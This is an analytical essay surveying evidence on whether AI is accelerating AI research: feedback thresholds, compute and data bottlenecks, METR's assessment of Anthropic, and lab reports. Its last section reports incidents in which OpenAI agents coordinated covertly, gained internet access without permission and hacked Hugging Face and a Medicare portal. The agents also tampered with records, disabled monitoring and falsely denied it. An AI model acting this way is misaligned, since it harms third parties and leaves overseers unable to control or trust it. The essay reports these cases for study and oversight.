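*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently reaches a similar threshold. The feedback sustains itself if its strength divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder is above 1.

In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing this ratio. A company could advance very quickly below the threshold by spending heavily, or pass the threshold and at first see nothing unusual. The two futures in the table of doublings above are also hard to tell apart early on, differing by only five months after three doublings. How steeply a benchmark curve rises is therefore only weak evidence of whether the loop is self-sustaining.

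Burtsev also shows that measuring one company may not be enough. Suppose that each of two companies has a ratio of 0.6 by itself, and that each also gains 0.5 from the other's advances, through published papers, shared software or people who change jobs. For the two together the ratio is

0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

so the pair is above the threshold although neither company is. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% comes from Anthropic's staff alone and could miss part of such a loop.

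Finding out which side of the threshold AI research is on would require tracking how much each new model adds to research productivity and how much harder the next advance has become. The companies hold most of that information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and found no public data on the last.

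## Whether compute, time or unautomated tasks would hold it back

A company that automated all of its researchers would still have a limited number of chips, and training a new model would still take months. Calculations based on r, the returns to research effort, mostly leave out such limits. Besides ideas getting harder to find, Chan and colleagues list shortages of computing power and data, tasks that AI can't do, and steps that take time however many researchers there are, though there is little evidence on any of these.

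### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which uses a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments accounted for 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of released models for only 10%. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats a shortage of chips for experiments as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

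The strength of the objection depends on whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, researchers and chips are substitutes, and a large team could choose its experiments so carefully that it needed few of them. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding chips eventually achieves almost nothing, just as a hundredth baker adds almost nothing to a bakery with one oven.

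Suppose that researchers and chips start out equally important, and that AI then multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand while the chips stay the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 330 times |
| 1 | About 32 times |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times |
| 0 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double it. Under such a limit, the feedback loop would run away only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, and in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

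*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity at 2.58, based on the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. The companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as happens when one input can replace another.

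But experiments may have to grow with the best models to stay useful, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, which counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run a company's chips could handle. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if they had no substitute for them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

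The same data therefore imply that a thousandfold larger workforce would help either a great deal or not at all. It might not help even if algorithms improve. If a company learns to train models with half the computing power, its experiments need less computing power, but it can also train a more advanced frontier model on the same chips, and its experiments then have to scale up to match that model.

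The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that puts research computing power at nine times that of final training. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Getting the ratio wrong would not bias the elasticity if the true ratio was constant. If it changed over the decade, the elasticity would be biased, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong.

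The dispute is about how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, chips that could run one full-size experiment can run a thousand small ones. That one-time gain can't sustain a feedback loop by itself, but if AI kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests, the same chips would support more and more research. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could plausibly improve the method. They also warn that small experiments may show little about what works at ever larger scales.

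### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people could finish in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Paying people cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and the returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it fits a common complaint that AI quickly finds the easy improvements and can't find the harder ones.

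Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models how much the remaining human tasks would matter. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Tadepalli points out that enough first-year computer science students would then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another.

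In this model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Efficiency includes doing a task better as well as doing it with less computing power.

Making AI more efficient isn't enough by itself, because the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, if AI could do half of all research tasks, an unlimited supply of AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. Teaching AI new tasks isn't enough either, because without efficiency gains it would have to spread the same amount of labour over more tasks.

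An explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, using natural logarithms:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

In everyday terms, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He counts only the 46% of horizon growth that came from better software, because the rest came from more chips. This gives a capability return of 3.45, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the limit set by human tasks about elevenfold.

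Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both returns | | | 49% |

An explosion happened in the 49% of simulations where both returns were above 1. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and describe past AI development. The simulations are more useful for identifying which return is more likely to prevent an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them, and in 37% it alone prevented an explosion.

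The capability estimate may also be too high, because METR chose its tasks to test AI and they may not be typical of research, which often involves projects lasting months. If long projects make up more of the work, each doubling of the time horizon automates less of it. But even at the bottom of Tadepalli's range, where a doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, the central capability return would be about 1.4, and efficiency would still be the weaker of the two.

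Estimates of efficiency growth differ enormously. One based on the falling price of running openly available models is 3.2-fold a year, while another is only about 9% a year. The low figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but changes that depend on training at a large scale supplied a factor of 2,700:

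6,930 / 2,700 ≈ 2.6

Only the remaining 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If efficiency improved by 9% a year, the efficiency return would be about 0.1, which would rule out an explosion on fixed chips. If it improved 3.2-fold a year, the return would be about 1.4.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest why the low figure may be too pessimistic. Companies have been buying more chips every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that work best on large numbers of chips. If the supply stopped growing, researchers could look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do, though nobody knows how much improvement they would find.

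Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed for training and experiments, so its results don't bear on the question Whitfill and Wu tried to answer. Its measure of research effort is also limited to staff. Ho and Whitfill's broader measure for OpenAI, which included computing power, grew at a rate of 1.15 instead of 0.86. Using that figure would lower the efficiency return to 0.8. AI with better research judgment than any person could make an explosion more likely, but the model treats such judgment as just another gain in efficiency.

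### The time each round takes

Training runs can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord defines "generation time" as the time one round of self-improvement takes, from an AI system to the better one it helps build. He shows that generation time determines whether growth can have a finite-time singularity.

Suppose that each round takes three months and squares a system's ability, starting from 2. In the first year ability goes

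2 → 4 → 16 → 256 → 65,536

and by the end of the second year it is a number with 78 digits. This is faster than any exponential, since every round multiplies ability by more than the round before. But the system has completed only eight rounds in two years, and each added a finite amount. Ability therefore never becomes infinite, however long the process continues and however large the improvements are.

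A finite-time singularity needs infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Rounds that halve in length each time, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, meet this condition. Rounds of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, found by dividing twelve by the number of the round, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, the improvements needn't get larger, because adding the same amount of ability each time is enough to reach infinity.

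Ord thinks the time between generations of AI almost certainly can't shrink below some minimum. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The faster kinds of improvement change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so their gains would probably run out soon. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that there are limits to how fast physical work such as chip manufacturing can go, which would slow self-improvement.

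Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds of improvement, become a steady exponential once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off. That steady rate could still be very fast. If the shortest possible round took a month and each round doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

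A minimum length for training runs makes the published calculations with the fastest progress harder to believe. In Chan and colleagues' route to progress ten times faster, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. The third doubling would then take less than three months, and the ninth only about fifteen days. If training runs took three months, a company could match that final pace only if each new model brought six doublings at once, a 64-fold gain, and the previous model would have to find all six.

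Companies might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, with further training or better tools, instead of starting a new one. They could also use efficiency gains to shorten training runs, though a gain used to save time can't also be used to make the model more capable. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either method could achieve.

### Data and answers that a computer can check

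Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People can also write examples for a model to imitate, but they may struggle to demonstrate skills that nobody has.

Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on a different source of data, the model's own attempts at problems. A computer checks the attempts, and the model learns from the ones that succeed. AI research is well suited to this because an agent can change a training method and quickly measure whether it helped, but in biology, checking an answer may require a slow, expensive experiment with noisy results. So even if a shortage of data didn't prevent an intelligence explosion, it could confine one to AI research and similar fields.

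Some measures of AI would not show this. METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite, as Ord points out, but this would only mean the AI did the kinds of computer task in the test with perfect reliability. The AI might still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

The research organisation Forethought replies that part of software progress is getting the same abilities from less data, so forecasts of a software intelligence explosion don't depend on a growing supply of data. It also thinks that if AI inside a data centre invented a much better way of learning from few examples, the method would very likely work on tasks in the outside world.

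This reply assumes that past software progress came mainly from better ways of learning. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of it came from better data. Some came from filtering web text, a gain that companies can seemingly make only once. Some came from specially designed practice tasks, and AI could help produce many more of those. If Millidge is right, whether data holds back an explosion depends on whether AI can make good training material for itself.

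### Twenty years from automated research to takeoff

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) combines several of these limits. The essay argues that AI will probably automate the whole process of building its successors between 2028 and 2032, but that a takeoff might not follow until the 2040s.

Models think much faster than they learn. The essay estimates that they produce text 100 to 1,000 times as fast as humans, but a model gains deep new skills only when a company builds the next version, which takes weeks or months. Most of that time is spent waiting for chips to finish their work, so automating the staff would save little time. More chips would help, but the essay predicts that growth in the supply will slow sharply after about 2032. Robots that build more robots would eventually end the shortage.

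| Step | Expected dates |
|---|---|
| AI automates the building of new models | 2028 to 2032 |
| AI makes robots useful for a wide range of work | 2030 to 2034 |
| Robot-run industry can supply as much computing power as human industry | 2034 to 2039 |
| Computing power grows a thousandfold | 2044 to 2050 |

The last step assumes that robot industry doubles every year, which would make it 1,024 times larger after ten years. The essay presents this timetable as the longest a takeoff could take. Its author gives a 50% chance of a takeoff by 2032, because somebody could at any time invent a faster way for AI to learn.

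The essay's boldest assumption is that AI that can do all the work of building models would have no significant advantage over people in inventing such a method. Companies could run millions of these systems, and Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI is already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. These systems could also write down their discoveries for others to read, so some knowledge would accumulate between training runs, though notes are a poor substitute for practised skill. Cunningham and colleagues think that even a narrow AI, trying only to improve its benchmark scores, might discover methods that let models learn while in use.

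The upper bound is also uncertain. The essay assumes that a thousand times as much computing power would make each round of model-building a thousand times faster, which would cut a three-month training run to about two hours. More chips can run more experiments at once, but some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If Ord is right that there is a minimum generation time, the rounds would stop getting shorter long before they reached two hours.

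Commenters on the essay also dispute the slowdown in chips. One argues that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will expand its factories to avoid another shortage of space like the present one, and that Google and Chinese companies could make up for delays elsewhere. The author replies that transistors are now barely shrinking, and that output depends on a limited number of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Local opposition to data centres could make the slowdown worse. At least twenty projects in the United States were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, according to an *Economist* report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

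The date also depends heavily on how quickly the robot industry can double. If each doubling took two years instead of one, the thousandfold increase would arrive between about 2054 and 2059; if it took six months, between about 2039 and 2044. One commenter on the essay puts the robot industry at $50 billion a year, five times its size twenty years ago, which works out to one doubling every eight or nine years. The same commenter mentions an optimistic projection of $2.5 trillion by 2035, which would require a doubling about every 19 months.

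Current sales of humanoid robots are a poor guide to future demand. About 85% of sales are in China, where education and research account for roughly three-quarters of demand, so few buyers yet want the robots for ordinary work. Investors might still pay for robot factories before the robots are profitable, as they did for data centres, and one commenter would therefore put the start of mass production a few years earlier. But robots affect the date of a takeoff only if nobody finds a faster way for AI to learn in the meantime.

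## Whether AI research is already accelerating

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is now the main reason. If chips, training time or unautomated tasks were already a hard limit on AI research, the pace should have stayed roughly level while AI took over more of the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is.

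### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, contributing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic invited METR and did not pay it, but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

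The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Calculation | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
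| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, making about as much progress in 12 months as it would previously have made in 23. Most of the METR team estimated the overall speedup at "around twice", based partly on non-public evidence. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing that last assumption moves the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the benchmark scores alone can't prove that the pace has doubled.

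METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. The choice of comparison period could also distort the result, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, making any later rise look steeper. Models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, where differences between them are harder to measure.

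Unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more believable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Anthropic's newer internal models don't fit that explanation, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The distinction matters because one lucky discovery could explain a single jump, while a steeper trend needs a cause that keeps operating.

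METR doesn't seem to have found what it hoped or expected to. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts.

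Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the argument. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

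METR disclosed weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety research, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

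An episode from August shows how much a public document can leave out. Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, called it more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

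The factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. Under the policy, progress is dramatically accelerated when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's own work is a plausible cause. In the papers for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. That is probably right if the comparison period was typical. If 2024 and early 2025 were unusually slow for Anthropic, its rate of progress could have doubled on METR's measure but not yet on the policy's.

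### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Applied to the figure of 1.9, it means that AI by itself has raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times the old one, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used when they revised their forecasts. If AI deserved only half the credit, its contribution would be 1.45.

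Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is redacted. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas because AI does the setup. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much to credit AI.

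AI mostly helps people do research and doesn't yet do it alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon be able to.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that a doubling implies an enormous change in how fast researchers work, though it may sound modest compared with the forecasts that people built on it. Her calculation depends on three assumptions.

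The first concerns how much of AI progress comes from software. Progress in effective compute comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms, and AI help speeds up only the algorithms. Suppose that each normally supplies half of the progress. For the total to double while training runs grow as before, software has to supply 1.5 instead of 0.5:

1.5 / 0.5 = 3 times its usual pace

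If software normally supplies two-thirds, it has to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second assumption is that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in the search for better software. In the simple formula that Cotra uses, the pace is the square root of labour multiplied by computing power. If AI multiplies only the labour, the labour has to rise by the square of the change in pace:

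2² = 4

3² = 9

The third assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to compensate. After several months at the higher pace, researchers would need more help than they did at the start. Cotra estimates they would need enough to work at about ten times their normal speed, though she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

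A tenfold speedup means that a researcher does ten days of thinking, reading, coding and talking in each calendar day. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people rarely do ten times the useful work of one.

Cotra doesn't give numbers for the third assumption, but the returns to research effort can supply some. If r is 1, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the research effort needed to keep up the same pace. Assume too that software efficiency normally triples each year and is now improving 2.5 times as fast as that:

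| Assumptions | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Labour and computing power count equally, and ideas don't get harder to find | 6 times |
| The same, but labour counts for one-third instead of half | 16 times |
| The same as the first row, but researchers also have twice the usual computing power for experiments | 3 times |
| The same as the first row, but ideas get harder to find, after three months at the faster pace | 14 times |
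| The same, after six months | 32 times |

Ten is a sensible middle value, but the calculation can't distinguish a threefold uplift from a thirtyfold one. The third row corresponds to Tadepalli's suggestion that Anthropic's researchers also got more chips for experiments. METR's finding about training computing power doesn't necessarily refute this suggestion, because a company can expand its experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

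METR's result also bears on whether a shortage of chips will stop an intelligence explosion. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips were 0.5, software progress could not reach 2.5 times its normal pace without more computing power for experiments. So either AI labour is a better substitute for chips than Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate implies, or Anthropic's researchers got more chips and Tadepalli is right about part of the acceleration.

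### Staff estimates and lines of code

Cotra points out that Anthropic's employees report an uplift of about 12, which is close to her ten. The agreement doesn't count for much, because the 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR already distrusted such figures in May, when it criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse answer options (METR, 2026). Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the report overlooked the possibility that AI might accelerate research substantially well before automating it fully. METR believes it found this kind of acceleration in October.

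People who feel faster with AI also don't necessarily produce proportionally more value. In a separate survey, METR (2026) found that the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Researchers may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test for the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April. The test is whether the company would be equally happy without AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. According to the essay, it is very unlikely that the models were worth that much.

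Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports but has others. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic itself says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) based his estimate of a more than twofold uplift on this figure, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. To see roughly how, apply Cotra's type of formula to a researcher's own work and give coding one-third of the weight:

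8^(1/3) = 2

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the eight is too high to begin with.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI reported in November that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

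A doubled success rate is not a doubled pace of research. To use invented figures, suppose that a task takes a person three hours, that checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and that the person redoes every failure from the beginning. The average time per task is then

at 23% success: 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours

at 46% success: 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours

The person would have gone from 1.07 times to 1.4 times their speed without AI. If checking took an hour, the March agents would have slowed the person down, but the October agents would still have helped. Gains can therefore appear rather suddenly once agents become reliable enough, even if their success rate rises smoothly.

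The figure also depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. As they learn what agents are good at, the success rate could rise without any improvement in the models. Or they could hand over harder tasks, so that the figure understates the improvement. OpenAI's data include little about the work that researchers keep for themselves. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of coding and experiments.

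Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organization.

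A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded less sceptical. In an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

These statements can both be true. When ideas get harder to find, a company needs more research effort just to maintain its pace, and AI may have supplied the extra effort. A steady trend is good evidence against an acceleration, but it doesn't prove that AI's help is unimportant. The measured trend deserves more weight than the remark, because executives have reasons to give AI credit in interviews. Google's experience makes it harder to assume that the whole industry is moving at the pace METR found at Anthropic.

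### Discoveries that outsiders can count

People outside the AI companies can check whether AI is speeding up discoveries. In an August note for METR, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discovery in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. Companies can't redact these records, and discoveries are a more direct measure of progress than lines of code or employees' impressions.

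But the number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking and what they choose to publish. A surge in reported software faults, for instance, could come from better AI or from more people running the same AI. Results take time to appear, and companies may keep their best algorithms secret, so a public record could stay flat while research inside the companies sped up. A study from August also can't include anything discovered in the autumn.

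More AI discoveries in mathematics or security would show that AI can do valuable new work, but they wouldn't necessarily mean faster AI research. The feedback loop depends on whether AI also finds better ways to build AI.

### Work that is hard to mark

METR's estimate for Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks. Choosing a new research direction is harder to grade, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and people may disagree even then.

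In November, METR extended its time-horizon tests to some of this less tidy work by adding longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, as METR's own researchers do. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

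Even in programming, passing an automated test is easier than writing code that people want to use. In March, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A model's benchmark scores may therefore improve faster than its usefulness in a laboratory.

This weakness limits what one can conclude from the doubled pace, but it may not slow the pace much. A company can let people choose the directions while AI carries out the experiments, and Anthropic seems to have accelerated this way. Human judgment would become the bottleneck only when people could no longer choose directions as fast as the AI could test them, which may happen soon if researchers really do work ten times as fast as before.

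### An acceleration that could fade

A single improvement in research tools could speed up progress for a while without starting a self-sustaining loop. Suppose that AI makes researchers ten times as fast overnight and then never helps them any more than that. On the assumptions of equal weights, a software efficiency that normally triples each year and an r of 1, the pace jumps and then falls back as the easier ideas run out:

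| Time since the tenfold uplift | Pace of software progress | Overall pace, if software normally supplies half |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 3.2 times normal | 2.1 times normal |
| Six months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| One year | 1.3 times | 1.15 times |
| Two years | 1.1 times | 1.04 times |

Anyone who measured only the first month would see a doubling much like the one METR reported. After two years the doubling would have almost disappeared, even though the researchers would still be working ten times as fast as before AI.

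If Anthropic's pace has stayed high for most of a year, as METR's main analysis suggests, AI's help has probably kept growing. But that help can grow just because a company spends more on AI, and spending can't rise exponentially forever. The median researcher at OpenAI already used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, better models have to provide the growth. If Cunningham and colleagues are right, they would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for each point on the capabilities index. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April and 12 in October. That would be a very rapid rise, but the figures come from different kinds of poll, and METR trusts neither.

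## Whether people could keep AI researchers under control

As AI does more of the research that produces its successors, people depend more on it to do that research as they intend. Those who warn that an intelligence explosion could end badly argue that developers can't reliably choose an AI's aims or check what they are. Much of the new evidence on this comes from AI agents working inside AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

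### Agents that went beyond their task

OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its internal agents a series of cybersecurity tests, intending each agent to work alone. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got internet access without permission, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their work. Chan and colleagues, who describe the incident, warn that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developers' infrastructure, where people would struggle to contain them.

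The agents may have been trying only to do well on the tests. That goal would be far less dangerous than a plan to seize power, but it was enough to lead them to attack another company and try to cover it up. The setting was unusual because cybersecurity tests involve attacking something, and agents that write training code have less reason to break into other systems. The coordination between agents is more likely to carry over to other work, so a developer who relies on separate agents to check one another can't assume that they will stay separate.

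By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the government didn't hear of it until September. Later in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. These two cases are more worrying than the Medicare breach, even if they did less damage, because developers need the monitoring to notice other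 misbehavior.

Risk is hard to estimate from a count of incidents, because the count leaves out the number of tasks and any misbehaviour that nobody noticed. Nineteen cases would be a very low rate in ten million tasks but a high one in ten thousand.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, did this 48% of the time, and that the later GPT-6 Astra did it 0% of the time. A developer who knows what to look for can apparently remove a dangerous behavior within one generation of models.

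No failures in a test doesn't mean a failure rate of zero, though. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the test had 300 runs. A model that failed 1% of the time would still pass all of them about one time in twenty:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

Among 1,200 agents, a 1% failure rate would mean about twelve going out of bounds.

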